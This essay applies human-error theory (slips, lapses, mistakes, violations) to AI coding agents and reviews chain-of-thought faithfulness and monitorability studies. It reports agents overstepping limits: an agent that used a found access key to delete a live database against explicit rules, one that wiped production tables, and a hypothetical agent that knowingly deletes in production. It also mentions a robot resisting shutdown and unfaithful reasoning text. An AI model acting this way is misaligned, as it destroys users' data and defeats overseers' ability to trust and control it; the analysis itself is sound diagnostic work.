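# Classifying AI agents' errors as slips or mistakes when their intentions cannot be observed

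## What must be known to call an error a slip or a mistake?

Researchers who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip is an action that departs from what the actor intended because its execution went wrong, as when someone means to switch on the toaster but switches on the kettle. A mistake is an action carried out as intended under a plan that could not achieve the goal, as when a traveller catches the train she meant to catch but it does not stop at her station. The psychologists James Reason and Donald Norman developed the distinction from the 1970s on, largely from collections of everyday blunders. People who study accidents in hospitals and chemical plants still use it to classify errors.

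Reason's categories are the obvious ones to try when classifying errors by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. But every category refers to what the actor intended, so when an agent deletes the wrong database, the people responsible for it can't tell from the damage alone what kind of error it made.

### Reason's questions

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as the performance of an action that was not what the person intended. Reason's version, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, is a sequence of questions:

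1. Was there a prior intention to act? If not, the event was an involuntary action, and Reason does not count it as an error at all.
2. If there was, did the actions go as planned? If not, the error is a slip or a lapse. A lapse is a failure of memory in which the actor forgets or drops an intended step.
3. If the actions went as planned, did they achieve the desired outcome? If not, the error is probably a mistake, and the fault lies in the plan.

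In his medical examples, a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, even if the arithmetic and the handwriting are perfect.

These three questions leave out the violation, a deliberate departure from a rule the actor knows. Reason discusses violations separately, and the UK's Health and Safety Executive puts them on a different branch from errors in its classification scheme. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applies that scheme to 41 accidents in South Korea. Almost all violations in safety-critical work are well intended, according to *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a review of human factors in surgery. One of its examples is a surgeon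 who keeps operating despite knowing that a glove has a hole in it.

An observer who sees only the action cannot tell whether an error is a slip or a mistake. A prescription for 5 milligrams looks the same whether the physician accidentally left out a decimal point or believed that 5 was the right dose. *Reducing number entry errors* describes a similar case, in which someone types a number with one full stop too many. The characters on the screen are the same whether the person hit the key twice by accident (a slip), thought a full stop at the end of a number was harmless (a mistake), or wanted to disguise false accounts (a violation).

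The types also correspond roughly to three levels of behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished in 1983, which De Montfort University's *Types of Error* summarises. Skill-based behaviour follows well-learned, largely automatic routines. Rule-based behaviour means recognising a kind of situation and applying a stored rule to it. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning out what is going on and what to do when no rule fits. Slips and lapses belong to the first level and mistakes to the other two. The physician with the wrong formula made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who leaves the dose alone because they don't know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment makes a knowledge-based one. A rule-based mistake can also come from misapplying a good rule. Reason's example is a family doctor who, during a flu epidemic, sees a child with a fever and misses the meningitis.

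### An unclear boundary, even for people

Reason's chapter does not separate slips from mistakes as cleanly as his questions suggest. He classes "recognition failures", which include misidentifying objects and signals, among slips and lapses. He writes that train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that point. But a driver who passes that signal meant to pass it. The action went as planned but rested on a false belief, so by the second and third questions it should be a mistake.

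Norman's scheme has the same overlap. His "mode errors" are actions that would be right in the situation the person thinks they are in. In one experimental text editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while the program was waiting for commands destroyed the manuscript and then the means of recovering it. Norman classifies mode errors as slips, even though he grants that the intention, the specification of the act and its execution are all correct and that the fault lies in reading the situation.

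Real cases can also be hard to classify. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, an interview study with nurses, classified 16 reported errors as slips and lapses. In one of them, a busy nurse gave co-codamol to a patient whose prescription had just changed to codeine. She had seen the word codeine, and she also remembered that the patient had been on co-codamol since arriving. From her account, the error could have been a slip, in which habit overrode a correct intention, or a mistake, in which she briefly believed the patient was still on co-codamol and acted on that belief. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* likewise reports that some errors fitted more than one category.

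To classify an error as a slip or a mistake, an investigator needs to know what the actor was trying to do, what the actor believed about the situation, and which rules the actor knew. When the actor is a person, most of this information comes from their own reports. Norman, for example, collected only slips that the person or an observer wrote down immediately afterwards, with as complete a record as possible of what the person had been thinking.

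### Agents and the records they leave

Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model interprets a goal, plans subtasks, invokes tools, observes the results, revises its behaviour and produces an outcome. A tool call is a short piece of text, such as a database command, that a surrounding program executes for the model.

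An agent's trajectory is the full record of its inputs, reasoning, actions and tool results on one task. Developers already use trajectories to diagnose failures. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, gives a second language model the trajectory of each failed run, the error message and the grader's reasoning, and that model assigns one or more failure categories.

A trajectory often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. This gives investigators an advantage over Norman, who studied human error and had to rely on what people wrote down after the event. But experiments are needed to tell how far the text reflects what actually produced the command, and it does not always do so faithfully. It is also unclear whether agents have anything that deserves to be called intention. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term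 "cognitive errors" for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming a human-like mental state. Words like "meant" and "knew" can be used in the same provisional way.

### One command, four histories

Suppose a company keeps two copies of its customer database. The production database serves real customers. The staging database is a copy on which engineers try out changes first. An engineer asks an agent to delete expired rows from staging. The deletion tool needs the name of a saved connection, and there are two, `staging` and `default`. At this company `default` leads to production. Afterwards the log contains this line, and rows are missing from the live system:

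`purge-expired --db default`

At least four histories could have led to it.

In the first case, the agent had read the configuration and chosen `staging`, and it still meant `staging` when it wrote the command. But it wrote `default`, the name it had used in the previous twenty harmless queries. This is a slip of the kind Norman calls a capture error, in which a frequent sequence takes over from a similar but rarer one. One of his informants, who had recently been playing cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King".

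In the second history, the agent first noted that `default` was production and that it must switch connections before deleting anything. Sixty steps later, after a detour through failing tests, it ran the deletion on the connection it had been using all along. It had never revised the note. This error is a lapse because the agent forgot a step it had intended to take, whereas the agent in the first history had the right target in mind as it wrote.

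In the third, the agent never checked where the default connection led. On most development machines it leads to a test copy, and the agent assumed the same was true at a company where it isn't. Norman might well call this a mode error, and so a slip. But if a slip requires that execution went wrong, this is a mistake, because the agent wrote `default` as it intended. Something similar happened when the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. As Fortune (2026) reported, a small setup error on a new laptop misled the automation about what was real and what was safe to delete, and it erased the live system, including a database with years of course data.

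In the fourth, the agent knew that `default` was production and that deletions there were forbidden. But the staging connection kept rejecting its password, and the company overwrites staging with a fresh copy of production every night, so clearing the rows in production would clear them from staging by morning. The agent cleared them in production, which was a well-meant violation.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, reports failure patterns that resemble several of these histories. They include passing the wrong type of identifier from one tool to another, skipping an intermediate step, and "half-acknowledgment", in which a model identifies a constraint and then rationalises going ahead. The first two patterns describe only what happened, and each is compatible with more than one of Reason's types. Half-acknowledgment also describes what the model had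 registered beforehand.

Real incidents are harder to classify than invented ones. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) concerns a coding agent that was repairing the structure of a developer's database in July 2026. The agent ran a command in the database tool Prisma that required the address of a disposable "shadow" database, but it gave the address of the production database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. According to Prisma, the tool wipes the shadow database without asking at the start of every run, so one address in the wrong field is enough to erase real data. The agent would have run the same command whether it meant to enter a different address, mistook the production address for a disposable one, or did not know that the tool wipes the database at that address.

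An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, suggests that one action can be both a violation and a mistake. In April 2026, a coding agent working in the company's staging environment had a problem with its credentials. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the company's rules barred destructive commands without the user's explicit approval. The data were later recovered. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken its rules, had guessed, and had not understood the command. If that statement is accurate, the agent violated the rule about destructive commands and was mistaken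 about which database the volume held, though a statement made afterwards may not be reliable. Reason writes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

### Why the label matters

The four histories of the `purge-expired` command call for different repairs.

After the slip, better instructions would achieve little, because the agent already had the right plan. It lacked a check that the command matched the plan. According to Norman's account of how people catch their slips, such a check has to compare the act with the intention. A monitor with access only to the act can check whether it was performed well, but not whether it was the right act. A driver in Norman's collection kept asking a passenger to adjust the window when he meant the mirror, and he didn't notice the error because he was pronouncing "window" correctly. Similarly, a program that checks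 commands only for valid syntax would pass `purge-expired --db default`, while one that compared the command with the agent's stated target would stop it.

To prevent the lapse, the surrounding program could repeat the restriction to the model before every deletion, so that the model does not have to keep track of it through sixty steps of other work.

Neither repair does much to prevent the mistake. If asked to confirm that it wants to delete from `default`, this agent will confirm, because that is what it intends. Its stated target also matches its command. The agent needs to learn where `default` leads, either from a note or from a required query that reads the server's identity before anything is deleted.

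More information would not prevent the violation, because the agent already had the information it needed. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* links people's violations more to attitudes and social factors, and their errors more to limits on processing information. For an agent, the nearest counterpart to changing a person's attitudes would be training that changes how it weighs a prohibition against finishing the task. The company could also fix the staging password, which made the forbidden route attractive. A team that took the violation for a mistake would write clearer documentation, but the agent would commit the same violation after reading it.

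Giving the agent no credentials for production would have prevented the damage in all four histories. Crane made a similar complaint. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that he put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model, since the hosting company's interface let a single call delete a volume and its backups without confirmation. A barrier like that works whatever the agent intended, so a company that can build one should not wait for the diagnosis. The diagnosis matters for the next task, where the barrier may be missing. An agent that misapplied a rule about default connections will probably do so at every company with the same unusual setup, and will be reliable elsewhere. If it knowingly set a prohibition aside to get the job done, the name of the connection hardly matters, and the risk extends to every task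 that a rule prevents the agent from finishing.

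## What could count as an agent's intention?

The four histories of the `purge-expired` command depend on the assumption that the agent "meant" one database or another. In a real investigation, the investigator has to decide what "meant" refers to. It could refer to what the user wanted, the plan the agent wrote down, a state inside the model that steers its output, a goal that an observer ascribes to the agent to make sense of its behaviour, or nothing at all.

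Whether an error counts as a slip or a mistake can depend on whose intention it is measured against. For example, the agent that never checked where the `default` connection led did something the engineer did not intend, so by the engineer's intention the error was a slip. But the agent had decided to use `default` and wrote exactly that, so by its own intention the error was a mistake, because it carried out a bad plan correctly.

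### The user's goal

The engineer's goal is a poor standard for classifying the agent's errors, although it is the easiest candidate to establish because investigators can ask the engineer. All four histories depart from what the engineer asked for, so all four would be slips, and a team could no longer use the label to decide whether to add a check on commands or document the connections. "Mistake" would cover only cases where the agent did as it was told and the instruction was bad. Dividing the fault between user and agent this way is useful, but it is a different question from what kind of error the agent made.

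A developer's goal has the same drawback. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player tries to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the program ignored it and ran to the end. The program failed by the designers' standard, but if its goal was to reach the end of the level, it made no error.

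### One command under several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe introduced her subject under three headings: expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. An agent's log can contain something like all three. For example, an agent might write that it will purge staging, then run a command, and run it in order to clear expired rows.

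Anscombe held that one action can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example of a man at a keyboard whose single action can be described as typing, as preparing a handout for class, or as making his computer crash, which he doesn't know he is doing. Anscombe identifies the intentional descriptions by asking "Why?" in the sense that requests the person's reasons. The man can say why he is typing, but if asked why he is making his computer crash, he would reply that he didn't know he was, so his action is not intentional under that description.

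The purge command can also be described as running a purge, running it on the `default` connection, or deleting live customer records. The agent that never checked the connection acted intentionally under the first two descriptions. The agent that meant `staging` and wrote `default` out of habit acted intentionally only under the first. So slips and mistakes both involve something intentional. This fits Donald Davidson's view, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description".

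The error of the train driver who sees a red signal as green is hard to classify for the same reason. He meant to pass the signal, but not to pass a red one. We can't answer Reason's question of whether the action went as planned until we choose how to describe the action. For an agent, a sensible choice is the command with its arguments, because a check can inspect them before anything runs.

Anscombe's test also requires the actor to know, without observing themselves, what they are doing and why. Speaks thinks self-deception is a counterexample, since a self-deceived person acts intentionally but is wrong about the reason. Similarly, a model may have run a command intentionally even if its written reasoning misstates why.

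### The plan the agent wrote down

Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, summarises Anscombe's well-known example of a shopping list. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective corrects the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper changes the basket.

When someone fails to do what they intend, but not because of a false belief about the means or the possibilities, Anscombe calls the mistake one of performance, not judgment (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually explain this distinction by a difference in "direction of fit". Anscombe's distinction is close to Reason's between slips and mistakes.

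Calling a departure from an agent's written plan a slip assumes that the plan guides the agent's actions, as a shopper's list guides what he buys. But the plan might be more like the list a detective makes while following the shopper, in that it describes what the model is about to do without influencing it. Suppose the log contains "I'll run this on staging" and then a command with `--db default`. If the sentence didn't guide the command, then the sentence was wrong, and the command was not a slip from it. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents carry out the plans they write.

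Michael Bratman's theory, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives conditions that a plan must meet to count as an intention. An intention commits the person in a way that even a strong desire does not. It controls conduct, the person tends not to reconsider it without a reason, and it is a starting point for working out the means. Bratman also requires consistency, so someone who intends an end and believes that a certain step is necessary for it should intend that step too.

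Bratman's account explains lapses better than the others here. On his account, the agent that wrote itself a note to switch connections and later forgot had a commitment and lost it. The note alone doesn't establish that the agent had a commitment, since text stays in a log whether or not anything depends on it. Better evidence would be that the agent relied on the note before forgetting, for example by putting off a deletion because it had not yet switched.

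Bratman's plans are also partial, and people fill them in as they go. An agent might write "Delete the expired rows from staging" at step 3, which leaves open which connection to use, and add "use the default connection" at step 40. If the default connection leads to a different database, the agent's command departs from the first plan but follows the second, so the error is a slip relative to the first plan and a mistake relative to the second. The most specific plan the agent had when it acted is usually the better standard, because a check against the earlier plan would catch the error without revealing the agent's false belief that the default connection led to staging.

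An agent sometimes acts without a written plan. People can wave an arm without planning to, so John Searle distinguished a prior intention from an "intention in action", which exists only during the action. Reason's first question is about a prior intention. If only written plans counted as intentions, an agent that deleted a database without writing anything first would have made no error, which is hard to accept.

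### A state inside the model

Most philosophers of action since Davidson have treated intention as a mental state that explains what a person does. The counterpart in a language model would be a pattern of network activity that represents a target and guides the text the model produces. This candidate fits the habit-driven error best, because the model could represent `staging` while writing `default`. Evidence of this activity could also be used to correct a misleading log.

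Finding such a state would not be enough to show that the agent intended the command, even if the state influenced it. In a standard philosophical example, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. Philosophers call this "causal deviance" and disagree about whether the problem can be solved. Similarly, representing "do not touch production" might make a model more likely to write "production" in its next command. The prohibition would then have caused the error without being a plan to commit it.

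There may also be no such state to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, which an opponent could learn to expect. The program may find each one through a separate search of possible moves, with no component that represents discovered attacks in general. Smith and colleagues don't think language models are likely to work in exactly this way, but they use the example to show that predictable behaviour need not have a single internal cause.

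### A goal ascribed to explain behaviour

One way to predict a system's behaviour is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the "intentional stance". Smith and colleagues adopt a version of this, in which a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief helps to predict what the system does. Similarly, Anscombe wrote that an enquiry into a man's intentions should begin with what he actually does. Speaks replies that this may confuse how people find something out with what it is. For example, physicists detect electrons by blips on an instrument, but the blips are only evidence of the electrons.

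This approach has trouble identifying slips. An observer who assumes that the agent is rational will look for a belief that makes the command sensible, and can usually find one. For example, the observer might conclude that the agent wrote `default` because it thought `default` was staging, and so classify a slip as a mistake. The observer can identify a slip only by comparing the command with the agent's other behaviour, for instance if the agent chose `staging` for every other deletion, or would choose it in most reruns from the same point.

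### The counterfactual test

Computer scientists have tried to make these ideas exact. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts from an actor's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its preferences, expressed as numerical utilities. The actor intended action *a* if it performed *a*, had at least one alternative, and for every alternative *a′*:

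expected utility of *a* ≥ expected utility of *a′*

Their test case is a man called Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Given what Louis believed about the pedestrian, running him over was worse than not doing so, and therefore he did not intend it.

The same inequality can separate three of the purge histories. Suppose that clearing the expired rows from staging is worth 10 to the agent and that running any command subtracts 1 from that value. The other figures, also invented, depend on what the agent believes and how much it minds losing live rows.

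| What the agent believes about `default` | Cost it puts on losing live rows | Value of using `default` | Best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It leads to production | 100 | −101 | Use `staging`: 9 | Not intended: slip |
| It leads to the staging copy | 100 | 9 | Use `staging`: 9 | Intended: mistake |
| It leads to production, which overwrites staging tonight; `staging` rejects the password | 2 | 7 | Do nothing: 0 | Intended: violation |

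A second definition, from Ward and colleagues, covers outcomes. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it, although he knows that he will.

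The agent in the second row thinks `default` is staging. If the staging rows were certain to disappear anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and running the command 9. The agent would not run it, so by the test it intended to clear staging. If the live rows were certain to disappear anyway, doing nothing would be worth −100 and running the command −91. The agent would still run it, so it did not intend to lose the live rows.

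The agent in the third row, by contrast, intended the deletion in production, as a means. If the production rows were certain to be deleted anyway, the nightly copy would clear staging without the agent's help. Doing nothing would then be worth 8 and running the command 7, so the agent would not run the command. Ward and colleagues want this result. Their coffee-fetching robot intends to acquire the beans and to resist being switched off, because both are steps towards the coffee.

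The full definitions are more complicated, because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help others, to look good and to save tax, when none of these reasons alone would be enough to make her give. Both papers therefore define intention using a smallest set of outcomes that, once secured, would remove the reason to act. They differ in how they treat outcomes that depend on luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a video recommender that does best if the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only in that case. Ward and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the agent's decision cause the outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

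Under these definitions, what an agent intended also depends on how the investigator models the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it before it kills five others. The person at the lever intended the man's death if the model uses a single variable for the collision and the death, but intended only the collision if the model uses separate variables. Similarly, whether the violating agent intended the customers' loss could depend on whether an investigator treats "rows deleted from production" and "customers lose their records" as one event or two.

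The definition of an intended action is also weak for classifying errors because it assumes that the actor chooses well given its beliefs. An agent might know that `default` is production and that production is off limits, but fail to connect the two facts when it plans. Reason would call that a mistake, since the fault is in the plan. By the inequality, however, the action was not intended, which makes it look like a slip. The definition also cannot account for lapses, because it covers only one decision at a time, with nothing carried over from an earlier one.

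### Why the command alone fits several answers

The command is the same in every row of the table, and only the agent's beliefs and values tell the rows apart.

Smith and colleagues, writing about deception, argue that if you know any two of belief, desire and action, you can often work out the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. With language models, researchers are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations then fit the same behaviour. The argument applies equally to errors.

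Slips make the problem worse because inferring the missing part of the triad assumes that the action expresses the belief and the desire, and in a slip it doesn't. An investigator therefore needs separate evidence of the belief and the desire before concluding that the execution went wrong. Knowing that the agent believed `default` was production rules out the second row of the table, but not a slip or a violation. To tell those two apart, the investigator also has to know how much the agent wanted to avoid losing live rows.

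Changing the situation to see how the model reacts can also change the belief or goal under study. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, this test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers also offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the prompt named the explosive, in which case the first translation rested on a false belief, as a mistake does. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the new wording shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which case the translation looks more like a violation.

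The argument is weaker for agents doing routine work than for chatbots that may be deceiving someone. The user's instruction is good evidence of at least one goal, and the log records what the agent had read about the connections. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that agents are easier to interpret because their actions can contradict their words. But a log rarely shows how much weight the agent gave to a prohibition compared with finishing the job. So when the agent has recorded where a connection leads, I expect slips to be harder to distinguish from violations than from mistakes.

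Some questions about what an agent believed or intended may have no answer. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Likewise, an agent that set out to use "the test database" may have had no definite intention to use the connection named `staging` rather than whichever one led to a test copy. If its command reached production, there may be no further fact that would make the error a slip or a mistake.

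### No intention, or none that needs a mind

Finally, the agent may have intended nothing. Smith and colleagues mention a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The model is probably producing a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, an agent might write `--db default` because those words usually follow `purge-expired`. If that is the whole explanation, there was no intention for the command to depart from or carry out, so it was neither a slip nor a mistake.

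But habit explains human slips too. The words of Norman's card player were a slip because he was counting pages at the time. An agent can act by reflex at one step and still have a goal that organises the others, and those other steps are evidence of the goal. If the agent looked up the staging password when the connection failed, and returned to the deletion after each interruption, then "it was trying to clear staging" explains more than a list of reflexes would.

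That explanation does not require the agent to have a mind. Smith and colleagues point out that programmers often talk this way. A programmer notices that the model "thinks" the project uses one Python package manager when it uses another, adds a line to the prompt, and tries again. Describing the model this way is useful if the correction works. Ward and colleagues likewise offer a version of their test based only on whether the agent's behaviour changes once an outcome is secured. This version matches the one based on beliefs only if the agent adapts optimally to every change, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models do. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for judging whether an autonomous system that has caused harm acted intentionally.

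A functional notion of this kind is enough for diagnosis. A team deciding between a command check and better documentation needs to know what the agent's behaviour depended on, but not whether the agent is conscious or deserves blame. The team does have to name the plan it is using as the standard, so instead of writing only "the agent slipped", it could write "the command departed from the target the agent set at step 12", which a colleague can look up. The label is useful only if that target was guiding the agent's work, because a check that compared commands with a plan the agent was not following would stop good commands as readily as bad ones.

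## Does a chain of thought show what produced an answer?

An agent's chain of thought is the obvious place to look for evidence that a written target guided its work. Most experiments on whether to trust that text use exam questions instead of databases. With a question, researchers can plant a cause for the answer and then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Plausible, faithful, monitorable

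A chain of thought is plausible if it reads like a sensible route to the answer. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. It is monitorable to the degree that an observer can use it to predict or detect some property of the model's behaviour.

Suppose the agent writes "`default` is the local test copy, so this is safe" and runs the deletion. The sentence is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model used `default` because its last twenty commands had, and would have done so whatever it believed about the connection. It is still monitorable for one purpose, since a reader can see that the agent is about to delete something on `default`.

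Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation without checking that it is one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

Monitorability is the easier property to measure. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads the reasoning and predicts whether something such as a hint influenced the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a score from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). The score multiplies the share of influenced cases the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced cases it clears, so a monitor that flags every case scores zero. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 influenced cases and clears 80 of 100 uninfluenced cases scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

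Faithfulness cannot be scored directly, because nobody can observe the model's real reasoning and compare the text with it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names this lack of ground truth as a central obstacle. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They either introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, or alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

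### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a typical hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. These are models that anyone can download and that developers have trained to reason at length before answering. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
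3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count the share of kept cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and switches to the hinted option on 150 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 90 of those cases, its faithfulness rate is 90 / 150 = 60%. The other 350 questions don't count because the hint had no effect to report.

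The measured rate at which the model acknowledges the hint can be too low if some of the switches happened by chance. Suppose 30 of the 150 would have happened on any second attempt, and the reasoning in those 30 did not mention the hint. The model then acknowledged the hint in 90 of the 120 cases where it mattered, or 75% rather than 60%. The evaluation organisation METR checked how often chance switches happen in a version of the test where the hints point to correct answers. In its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 questions wrong on a first attempt and answered 16 of them correctly on a second, without any hint.

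Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted biasing features in prompts, such as worked examples whose correct option always had the same letter. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models gave other grounds in their reasoning. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer.

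Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length alone does not indicate that a chain is faithful.

Young's own rates are higher, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses is a weak predictor of its rate, and the kind of hint matters more. Models acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key in 79.4% of the cases where it swayed them, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 35.5%.

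### What counts as a mention

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a different standard for what counts as acknowledgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tested how much the standard matters by giving the same 10,276 cases to three classifiers. The first searched for keywords. The second did the same, then passed the unmatched cases to three LLM judges (language models that grade another model's output). The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

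| Model | Keywords (%) | Keywords, then three judges (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models for faithfulness in the middle column and seventh in the last. Most of the disagreement concerns reasoning that mentions a hint without visibly relying on it. A model might write that the professor favours B, work through the problem, and settle on B. A keyword search counts this as faithful, but a judge looking for reliance may not. For the professor hints, 883 cases passed the combined classifier but failed with Sonnet, while only 2 failed the classifier but passed with Sonnet.

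An investigator cares about reliance, but an LLM judge reads only the text, so even the strict rate depends on how reliance is expressed there.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test itself. They argue that a short text has to leave out much of what happens inside a network, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. In their replication on three small models, hint tests classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. Yet when they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

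They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one in a batch mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the figure approached 90% with 16 samples. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference. If the chance of a mention were the same for every question, 13% per sample would be enough to produce the 90% figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. An investigator with a single log effectively has one sample, so the per-sample rate is the relevant one.

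### Tampering with the reasoning

Intervention tests check whether the answer depends on the text of the chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the model already gives the answer it gives after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences came after the conclusion. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

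The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose the next lowest, 4.67%. The model's answer to that problem therefore depended on the reasoning it had written.

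The other two tests checked whether the reasoning helps through something other than its meaning. With rows of dots in place of the reasoning, the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly, so extra computing time alone did not explain why reasoning helps. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording.

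On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often produce the answer without written reasoning, and so depends on it less.

These tests measure whether the reasoning influenced the answer, which is only part of faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be accurate, and that reasoning the model relied on can be incomplete. But measuring influence is useful for classifying errors because it separates a plan that guides the agent's actions, like a shopper's list, from one that only describes them, like a detective's record of what the shopper buys.

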